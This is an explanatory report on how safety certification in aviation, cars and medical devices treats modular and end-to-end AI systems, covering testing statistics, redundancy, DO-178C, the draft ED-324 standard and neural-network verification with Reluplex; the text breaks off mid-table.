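# Safety certification and modular AI architectures in aviation, cars, medical devices and general-purpose agents

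## What are modular and end-to-end AI systems, and what is certification?

Safety rules require makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices to show that their products are acceptably safe. Certification, in the broad sense, is any formal finding that a product meets such rules, made before or after the product goes on sale. Regulators and engineers wrote most of these rules for products whose parts could be specified, tested and changed separately. Software that learns from data does not have to be built that way. A modular system consists of parts with defined interfaces, each specified and tested separately. In an end-to-end system, one jointly trained network maps inputs to decisions or actions. Driving software offers the clearest comparison because companies have put both designs on public roads.

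### One decision, followed through two designs

Suppose that a car is moving along a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans.

A modular car responds to a pedestrian in stages, following the sequence described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data, and a localization module determines the car's position on a map. The perception module detects the pedestrian in the data and represents her as an object, a box with a position, a speed and the label "pedestrian". The prediction module forecasts her path over the next few seconds. The planner, which chooses a course of action towards a goal, uses the forecast to produce a trajectory, in this case a hard stop within the lane. The control module converts the trajectory into commands to the brakes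 and steering.

Every handover between modules can leave a record that an engineer can read. If the car hits a pedestrian, the engineer can tell from the log whether the perception module missed her, the prediction module wrongly forecast that she would wait at the kerb, or the planner received a correct forecast and braked too late. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, count being able to find the faulty module as a major advantage of the design. Their historical example is Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles organised by the US military's research agency. Stanley's software had about thirty modules in six layers. A modular pipeline can still contain a lot of machine learning, and the perception module today is usually a neural network.

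The interfaces that make the pipeline readable also limit what passes through it. Once perception has reduced the scene to boxes, the planner cannot recover anything the boxes leave out. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street, a child may follow it, so the car should slow down. On a motorway, braking sharply may be more dangerous than hitting the ball. To handle both cases, perception engineers must have included "ball" in the list of objects to detect, and control engineers must have given it a different weight in each setting. There is no natural limit to the number of such rare situations, and each one takes engineering work.

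In an end-to-end car, the images of the pedestrian enter one network, and a braking command or a planned path comes out. Developers don't have to define "pedestrian" at any step in between, because they train the whole network on the driving task. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, they commonly begin by training it to imitate competent human drivers. They compare the network's output with what a driver did in the same recorded situation and adjust all the parameters, from the output back to the raw input, to shrink the difference. A second phase uses reinforcement learning, much of it in simulation, to reward larger safety margins and smoother driving in rare situations. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an early end-to-end system built at the chip maker NVIDIA, in which a network mapped the pixels of a single front-facing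 camera directly to steering commands.

Such a network can use cues that no engineer listed. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects, which a list of object positions would never convey. But if the self-driving car fails to brake for the pedestrian and the network has no intermediate outputs, an engineer has very little with which to work out why.

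Tesla has moved from a modular to an end-to-end system. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that the company had once preferred a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but had found it very hard to write human values as code, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the change to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, in which a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

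### Designs in between

Few current systems sit at either extreme. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call "end-to-end" an overloaded term. They apply it to any system whose developers optimise the path from input to driving output as a whole, even if the system keeps much internal structure. Some writers use "monolithic" to mean end-to-end, while *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reserves it for single models without intermediate tasks and uses "end-to-end modular" for several modules that developers optimise together.

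UniAD, a research system that Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, introduced, is a jointly trained network with readable intermediate outputs. It has named modules for tracking road users, mapping the road, forecasting motion and predicting which patches of ground other road users will occupy, with a planner at the end. The modules pass learned vectors to one another where a conventional pipeline would pass boxes. An engineer can still display the pedestrian's track, her forecast path and the ground she will cover. UniAD even keeps a piece of conventional optimisation after the network. Once the planner has proposed a path, a numerical routine looks for a nearby path with the lowest total cost, where

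cost = λ₁ × (distance from the proposed path) + λ₂ × (closeness to occupied ground, added up over the time steps),

and the developers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂. A larger λ₂ pushes the car further from the pedestrian and further from what the network proposed.

Readable outputs are weaker evidence here than in a modular pipeline. UniAD's planner draws on the upstream modules, but it also draws directly on the network's internal bird's-eye view of the scene. A correct pedestrian track therefore does not prove that the plan depended on that track. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) similarly argues that intermediate outputs offer clues about how a model represents the scene but little insight into how the network works inside.

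A more cautious design puts a learned part inside a conventional system. For example, a neural network detects a pedestrian, and hand-written software determines how the car responds. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes AI steadily spreading through individual modules in this way, and points out that the consequences of an error depend on what the module controls. If a network reads traffic signs and displays them, the driver still decides what to do. If the same network sets the car's speed, either it must make no errors or something else must catch them.

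A system can also reverse this arrangement by putting a conventional check around a learned core. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software, which it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as an end-to-end stack for the core driving task alongside a parallel "classical" safety stack. In the pedestrian example, the learned planner would propose a path, and the check would intervene if that path would hit her. This kind of check is a runtime monitor, a simpler, separately verified part that can override a complex one during operation.

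Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a superficially similar system. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. However, that layer is itself AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Someone still has to establish that it is reliable, and a conventional check is attractive because its reliability is easier to establish. Both companies' accounts are promotional, and neither gives enough detail for an outsider to judge how independent the check is.

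### What the word "modular" describes

"Modular" can refer to a system's architecture (it has distinct parts), its training (developers trained the parts separately) or the evidence about it (testers can examine each part on its own). A system that is modular in one of these senses is often modular in the others, but not always.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with distinct components that are trained jointly. One component fuses the sensor data, another interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder turns their output into predictions and trajectories. During training, the error signal passes through all of them. The model also produces explicit objects and road layouts, which give Waymo some separate evidence for validating the model's behaviour during operation.

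A developer could instead build one network with several outputs and score each output against its own criteria, a practice known as evaluation by function. This would produce modular evidence for a network that is not modular. A developer could also assemble separately trained modules but test only the finished car on the road, and so have a modular architecture without modular evidence. Writers already use these terms loosely and give the same product contradictory labels. Nebot and Berrio Perez present Tesla's software as a single network, whereas Ullrich and colleagues list Tesla and Wayve, a British developer of learned driving software, among "modular end-to-end" designs.

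Ullrich and colleagues explain that when the interfaces between software services are fixed, a developer can assure each service independently and later replace one without assuring the entire system again, provided that every service performs to its specification. Joint training weakens this benefit, because retraining a system to respond better to pedestrians may alter parameters that the rest of its behaviour depends on. Fixed interfaces also do not guarantee safety. In newer designs, prediction and planning depend on each other, since a pedestrian may stop if the car does not. Ullrich and colleagues warn that the circular reasoning in such a loop can produce bad behaviour even when every value crossing an interface is permissible.

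### The vocabulary of safety evidence

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the car failing to brake for a person in its path. A requirement is a testable statement of what the system, or one part of it, must do about the hazard. An illustrative requirement for the perception module is that it must report any pedestrian within 40 metres, in daylight, within a fifth of a second. Safety engineers expect traceability, a documented link from each hazard to a requirement, to the part that implements it, and to its test. Many rules also set an assurance level, a grade based on how bad a part's failure would be, which determines how much evidence the part needs.

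Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements were adequate to make the finished product safe and useful in its real setting. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a car's perception module might pass every test with standing pedestrians, but the car might still strike a person in a wheelchair because nobody wrote a requirement that covered wheelchair users.

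An end-to-end network is awkward to verify because it has no obvious part to which the requirement about 40 metres and a fifth of a second could apply. The developer is left with requirements on the behaviour of the whole car. Serious failures are so rare that measuring them by road testing alone takes an impractical amount of driving.

A safety assessment must also state the conditions it covers, because no product is safe everywhere. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions, such as certain streets, speeds or weather, that it is designed for and allowed to operate in. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how Waymo opened its service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025 within a geofenced area (a zone with a digital boundary) and expanded that area as operating data confirmed the system's performance there. A medical device is similarly limited by its intended purpose, which is the use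 the manufacturer declares. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

### Who makes the finding

In some fields an authority must agree before the product goes on sale or into service. An airliner design needs a type certificate from a body such as the US Federal Aviation Administration before aircraft of that design can carry passengers. The US Food and Drug Administration "clears" many medical devices of moderate risk once the maker has shown that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market; it reserves the word "approval" for a stricter review of the devices with the highest risk. Cars in the European Union need type approval, which means that an authority verifies compliance with the applicable standards before the manufacturer may market the vehicle, as ETSC's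 *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* explains. (ETSC is the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation.)

Cars can face an official examiner before sale in Europe, but not in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle safety regulator, issues no type approvals. Under federal law, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles comply with federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) argues that self-certification avoids the cost and delay of government testing before sale and lets new technology reach the market quickly. A manufacturer's certification can be challenged later, and NHTSA has run a compliance testing programme since 1968.

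A voluntary standard has no legal force of its own. Companies and engineers agree on its text through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics in cars. A carmaker may still write the standard into its suppliers' contracts, which leaves them little choice about following it. A regulator may also accept the standard as one way of meeting a binding rule.

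### The claim at issue

The claim is that the rules favour modular designs, that this slows the move to end-to-end planning, and that similar rules could apply to general-purpose agents. These agents are AI systems that plan and act with tools on tasks their developers did not specify in advance.

Rules can favour modular designs without forbidding other designs. If a rule requires a requirement, a test and a documented trace for each part, a developer with one large network has fewer parts to specify and test, and must find another way to satisfy the assessor. How much this matters depends on whether the rule requires evidence for each part or allows evidence about the whole product, and on whether an authority checks the product before sale.

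The claim about slowing is causal and harder to establish, because developers have their own reasons to avoid a single opaque network. Ullrich and colleagues write that modular stacks still predominate in deployed vehicles, and link this to unresolved problems of explanation, trust and safety assurance. That is consistent with the claim, but engineers' caution could explain it equally well, even without a regulator. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. His argument concerns safety, but Waymo also has a commercial interest in it. To show that certification has an effect, we would need evidence that developers choose differently where the rules differ.

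Certification terms are harder to apply to general-purpose agents. The pedestrian example worked because a car has a known task, a bounded set of streets and a recognisable list of ways to hurt people. An agent that both repairs software and books travel has no comparable operating domain unless someone imposes one, and without a stated use it is unclear what its safety case would need to show.

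## Why does certification favour systems built from separate parts?

The safety rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices use different terms, but manufacturers follow much the same steps under all of them. For an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, the manufacturer first lists the hazards, the worst of which is an overdose. It turns this hazard into a requirement, for example that the pump must stop within a second if the flow rises a tenth above the prescribed rate. It allocates the requirement to a sensor that measures the flow, a program that compares the reading with the prescription, and a valve that shuts the line. It then assigns assurance levels, a high one to the comparison program and a low one to the program that dims the screen at night, and collects the evidence each level requires.

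An assessor can check the resulting file by tracing one function through it. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) quotes Mike DeWalt of the US Federal Aviation Administration, who described how its reviewers picked one function, such as control of the left aileron (a hinged surface on the wing that rolls the aircraft), and followed it all the way down through testing and the management of software versions. An assessor can't trace a single function this way in an end-to-end network, because the parameters that move the left aileron may also contribute to every other command.

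Tests from the outside cannot show that a product's most dangerous functions are safe enough, which is one reason assessors need to look inside the product.

### The limit of black-box testing

A black-box test feeds inputs to a system and checks the outputs without examining the internal structure. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of surviving it:

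e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

Showing by testing that a system meets a target of one failure per thousand hours takes 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months. The target most often quoted for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Testing one unit to show that would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. The target is not excessive, because Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

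Testers can run many units at once, but testing a thousand units would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. They also examine a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. They applied this method to data from six experimental programs, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. For the extrapolation to reach that target, engineers would first have had to find a last bug that would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing to appear.

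Cars have a less demanding benchmark, since human drivers crash fairly often. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to miles. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and minor crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet had no more of them than human drivers do.

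Waymo has now recorded more than 200 million driverless miles, so the lower figure is achievable. But a company accumulates that many miles by operating a service, which is too late to help decide whether the service should be allowed to start. Simulation is faster, and a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), accepts that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulated test set-up and the software that judges each result can be trusted.

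### Two channels and the assumption of independence

Now suppose that an aircraft has two channels, each able to perform a critical function alone, and that the function fails only if both channels fail in the same hour. Each channel fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. Showing this takes about 300,000 hours of testing per channel, which a hundred units could complete in four months. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in a given hour is

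10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in 10 billion. A black-box test of the same claim would take 30 billion hours. The two separate tests take 600,000 hours between them, a saving by a factor of 50,000.

This saving comes from redundancy, which a modular design does not automatically provide. In the driving pipeline of perception, prediction and planning, every module has to work, so if each of the three fails once in 100,000 hours, the system fails up to three times as often as any one of them. Failure rates are multiplied together only where one part can do another's job or catch its mistakes. Engineers still need separate parts to build in that redundancy.

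Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities also requires that the channels fail independently. For hardware faults, Butler and Finelli find this assumption reasonable if the components have separate housings and power supplies and are electrically isolated from each other. Software faults are mistakes in human reasoning, and two teams can make the same mistake. In Butler and Finelli's example, two channels share a fault that makes both fail once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, so an engineer might conclude that the channels were independent. But the system would be a thousand times less reliable than the calculation implied.

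Knight and Leveson (1986) report the best-known test of the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification without communicating. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

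Shared mistakes are only part of the reason versions fail together. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, and that this alone makes versions fail together, even if their programmers work in complete isolation. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs independently fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones, then each program fails on one input in a thousand. Multiplying the two rates predicts a joint failure on one input in a million, but the true figure is one in 10,000. The same problem could affect two neural networks used as independent channels, since fog or glare may be hard for both.

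Some proponents of the multi-version method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The dispute matters less than it might seem, because the experiment used programs that failed often enough to study, and even a favourable result could not have established independence at one failure in a billion hours. When versions do not fail independently, an engineer cannot calculate the gain in reliability by multiplying their failure rates. Several versions may still bring a worthwhile gain, however, as later work by Hatton found, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

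Modular developers therefore cannot prove a failure rate of one in a billion for complex software either. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation software guidance of the time, which set no numerical targets for software errors because no available method could support them. It called for good development practice and documentation instead. In their 2011 review, they complain that engineers still had little hard evidence of how much such practices help. The developer of an end-to-end network could fairly object that a modular competitor's file is more conventional but offers no better proof. However, a file organised by part gives reviewers many more places to find a mistake.

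### Four pressures towards modularity

One reason is that testing a part to a modest reliability target takes far less time than testing a whole system to an extreme one. Manufacturers can also often take data on a part from its use in earlier products, as Littlewood and Strigini note. An end-to-end network has no internal parts to test separately, but its developer can recover some of this advantage by adding an independent check outside the network and arguing for a modest failure rate for both the network and the check.

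Some of the extra difficulty comes from machine learning itself, so modular systems with learned parts face it too. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes three problems with any learned component: engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular parameters, reviewers cannot check a model by reading it as they would a specification, and the usual measure of test coverage is uninformative. Testers of conventional software record how much of the code their tests have run, because code that no test has reached may hide unintended behaviour. A neural network runs nearly the same code for every input, so one randomly chosen image can score high coverage while showing almost nothing about the network's behaviour. A modular design confines these problems to the learned modules.

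Grading is a second reason certification favours separate parts. Less critical parts need less evidence, but only if their faults cannot spread to critical parts. Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems, with barriers such as separate computers or protected memory. Aviation's software levels and the car industry's rules for dividing a safety grade between parts formalise this idea. If one network decides both when to brake for a pedestrian and how gently to pull away from traffic lights, no barrier separates the two functions, so the stricter grade applies to everything the network does. Parts outside the network, such as the seat heaters, can still be graded separately. Conventional engineers have given up some separation too. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini already noted plans to put all of an aircraft's software on a few large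 computers.

Manufacturers also want to reuse earlier approvals. The developer of a modular system can carry an approved braking controller and its evidence into the next car. The developer of an end-to-end system can reuse a whole frozen model in a product with the same sensors and operating domain, but cannot extract its pedestrian detection for use elsewhere. In both cases, reuse is weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two software products are. A good track record also adds less than one might expect. For someone with no prior opinion of a development method, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed, so ten successes out of ten still leave a one in twelve chance of failure.

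Of the pressures towards modular design, the need for re-approval after a change is the hardest for developers of end-to-end networks to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure. The developer of a modular system can try to confine this work to the changed part, but retraining an end-to-end network in principle means starting the work again.

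The same problem affects evidence from the road. Jones (2025), in the mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND calculation, which assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Miles driven with last year's software are evidence of this year's safety only to the extent that the two versions behave alike. A developer can rerun a large set of recorded and simulated situations after each retraining, which takes little effort but tests only those situations. The developer can also freeze the model, or agree the permitted changes with the regulator in advance, as makers of some medical devices do.

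### How the need for evidence shapes a design

Johnson and Butler, who worked at NASA, wanted engineers to consider how hard a system would be to validate before choosing its architecture. Under their principle of "design for validation", a team would choose a less capable design that needed little experiment over one with exceptional performance that required measuring hundreds of parameters. One of their worked examples is a computer with five redundant processors and a target of one failure in a billion. To show by experiment that no single fault could make it fail, engineers would have to inject more than a million faults. At one minute each, this would take almost 1.9 years of continuous testing. Johnson and Butler would instead design the system so that a mathematical proof could replace the experiment.

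Thomas and Conrad apply similar thinking to driverless trains, which have to recognise people and obstacles on the track. Developers use neural networks for this because nobody can fully specify what an obstacle looks like. Thomas and Conrad judge that the available methods can justify only the lower safety grades for a single network, which is not enough for most safety-critical uses, so the architecture has to provide the remaining assurance. They suggest pairing the network with a conventional checker, letting several dissimilar networks vote, comparing the output with maps and satellite positions, and monitoring for inputs unlike the training data. They advise developers to write the safety case alongside the design and use the uncertainties it exposes to choose between architectures.

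The paper also suggests dividing the operating domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own requirements and tests. This would provide some evidence in separate pieces without dividing the network. The paper surveys methods and makes proposals, so it shows how safety engineers reason about architecture, but it does not document a railway that abandoned a design for lack of evidence.

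The amount of extra architecture a train needs depends on the safety target, and railway engineers have not agreed on one. Some would use the human driver as the benchmark. The simple assumption that a driver makes one error per thousand hours leads to a demanding target for the perception system. But Thomas and Conrad cite an analysis of railway accidents in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. If the authorities accepted a benchmark based on what drivers actually achieve, the target could be much less demanding, and the network would need less extra architecture around it.

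## How does aviation certify software that contains a neural network?

Aviation engineers work from three linked guidelines, which regulators accept as ways of meeting their rules. ARP4761A covers safety assessment, ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C covers software. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that shows how the guidelines fit together, designed for a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Just after an aircraft touches down, three cameras photograph the runway. A neural network uses the images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A flight management system and autopilot then steer it back to the centre line.

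### From aircraft function to line of code

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out what would happen if the function, keeping the aircraft on the runway, failed or misbehaved. The result sets an assurance level. According to the glossary of The Air Current, an aviation news service, levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Paul and colleagues assume level A for the runway system so that their analysis covers the hardest case. Engineers then divide the function between systems, and each system into items, which are individual pieces of hardware or software. Every item gets its own requirements and its own level.

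DO-178C applies once certification reaches the individual software item. It lists objectives that the developer must show have been met, such as that the code complies with its requirements. The number of objectives depends on the software level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision, each shown to change the outcome by itself |
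| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

The number of objectives rises most from level D to level C. It rises by only nine from C to A, but level A requires much more thorough tests, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of the objectives, compared with five at level C.

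DO-178C also requires traceability. For the runway system, a high-level requirement might be that the software reports the distance from the centre line to within half a metre. At levels A to C, developers break this down into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They record which code implements which requirement, so a reviewer can find out why any line is there.

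The last column of the table describes structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. Any gap means a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no requirement. Suppose a program deploys the thrust reversers if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse thrust. Level A requires at least three tests of this decision: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false while the other stays true.

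### Where a network breaks the chain

The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. In each layer, it multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. Developers can write requirements for this code and trace every line to the definition of the network. It is harder to trace that definition to the requirements above it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, describes the links between requirements as "broken" at this step, because the learned algorithm replaces the low-level requirements.

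Structural coverage fails too, as Thomas and Conrad warn for trains. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can exercise 100% of a network. Many networks use an activation function called a ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A single image will usually send some of the network's nodes down each of the function's two branches, so even the stricter measure for level B would show almost nothing untested.

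The FAA adds that engineers may be unable to list the ways a learned item can fail, and they need that list to work out the consequences for the aircraft. It still expects the parts of the process above the item level to work. Its regulations require a system to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, regardless of how the developer built it. The gap is therefore in the guidance for software and hardware items, where regulators and industry are trying to fill it.

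### The machine learning constituent

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked on how to certify software that contains neural networks since 2019. It published a statement of concerns in 2021 and is now drafting a standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft. The draft centers on the machine learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing they need to run, which developers treat as a single entity for assurance.

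In the runway example, the constituent might contain the network and the software that crops and scales the camera images. Engineers would write requirements for the constituent as usual, and conventional guidelines would still apply to everything outside it. Inside it, evidence about data and training replaces the missing trace to low-level requirements. The draft keeps the modular chain down to the constituent but does not require developers to divide the network further.

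The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same concept and calls the replacement evidence "learning assurance". Under EASA's concept papers, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, developers must define how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data has to be, and check that it meets those requirements. They must also show that the data suits the operating domain, test the model on data kept separate from training, and quantify how far its performance could drop on new inputs. Finally, they must document how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the finished weights. A reviewer who finds an error on wet runways could then check how many wet runways were in the training set, even though the error can't be traced to a line of code.

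The standard's first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known correct answers, and only frozen models, whose parameters do not change after approval. It will apply no higher than level C. The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. It regards learning AI as a research topic.

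The cap at level C strongly influences system architecture. A single network that did everything from reading the camera to moving the rudder would probably be level A, so its developer could not use the standard. Aviation's guidelines allow an item with a lower level to contribute to a catastrophic failure condition if independent parts with higher levels keep its errors from causing the catastrophe. A level C network therefore needs conventional parts around it, such as a runtime monitor. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that merely placing the network inside a larger system does not justify a lower level.

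### What regulators have adopted so far

ED-324/ARP6983 has not been published. The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot. When it presented its slides, it was aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The standard will take longer to cover reinforcement learning. The committee has left the method to a second issue, and EUROCAE lists a separate report, due by 30 June 2027, on what the standard would need to cover it. This matters for planners because the quality of a decision often depends on what happens many steps later, and developers may have no correct answer to use as a label. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for such labels by rewarding outcomes. A frozen planner trained only to imitate recorded decisions would count as supervised learning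 and could fall within the first issue, up to level C.

EASA has moved faster on guidance. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists a person (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). Its March 2024 concept paper covered the first two levels. A proposed new issue, published in June 2026, adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Concept papers are guidance for early applicants and carry less weight than rules.

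The rulemaking began with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes unsupervised as well as supervised learning. The proposal sets out a generic framework, which EASA planned to apply to particular areas of aviation through a second proposal in 2026.

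The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is only level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company and the FAA agreed on what evidence about the network's design, training data and test results would show compliance. The agreement does not certify a finished product.

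Level A remains a research question. Paul and colleagues approach it through three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual objectives. The developer argues that the system's defined behaviour matches what its users need (intent), that the implementation matches the definition (correctness), and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). They found the approach promising but in need of further work on robustness and practicality, and their study is not FAA policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, an FAA research report from June 2026, evaluated existing verification methods and monitoring during flight. It is based on a project that ended in September 2024 and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

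The two regulators also disagree about what to examine. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 focuses on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished model. It wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. EASA's main worry is that the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. Until the regulators agree, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to develop learned components "in a modular way" that can satisfy the stricter authority on each point. This advice is direct evidence that manufacturers see modularity as a way to cope with certification, but it doesn't show what they have built.

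### ACAS Xu and the limits of proof

Mathematical proof could in principle replace some of the missing evidence, since it covers inputs that nobody tested. The standard research case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It takes seven inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, both speeds, and its own last advisory, and chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

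ACAS Xu originally used a lookup table of scores, which its designers had calculated for every advisory in a very large number of situations. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, and all 45 together take up less than 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation, and that splitting the table between small networks made them about as fast as looking up an entry.

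*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can prove statements about such networks. If each ReLU node is fixed as either on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero), the network reduces to linear equations, which the simplex method solves quickly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them by temporarily letting a node's output be inconsistent with its input and correcting the inconsistency later.

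A simplified version of Katz and colleagues' own example shows the method. Take a network with two hidden nodes whose output is

max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

and ask whether the output can reach 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and sets the output to 0.5. The output is the sum of the two nodes, so it raises the first node's output to 0.5. That node's input is still zero, which breaks the ReLU rule, so it raises the input to 0.5 as well. This input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The second node now receives −0.5 and returns zero, and all the values agree. Reluplex has found an answer without guessing whether either node was on or off.

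To prove a safety property, engineers ask Reluplex for an input that violates it. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds. When the program has repaired the same node five times, it guesses that the node is on or off, and goes back if the guess leads to a contradiction. Katz and colleagues often found that guessing about 10% of the nodes settled all the others. They tested ten properties, including these five:

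| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
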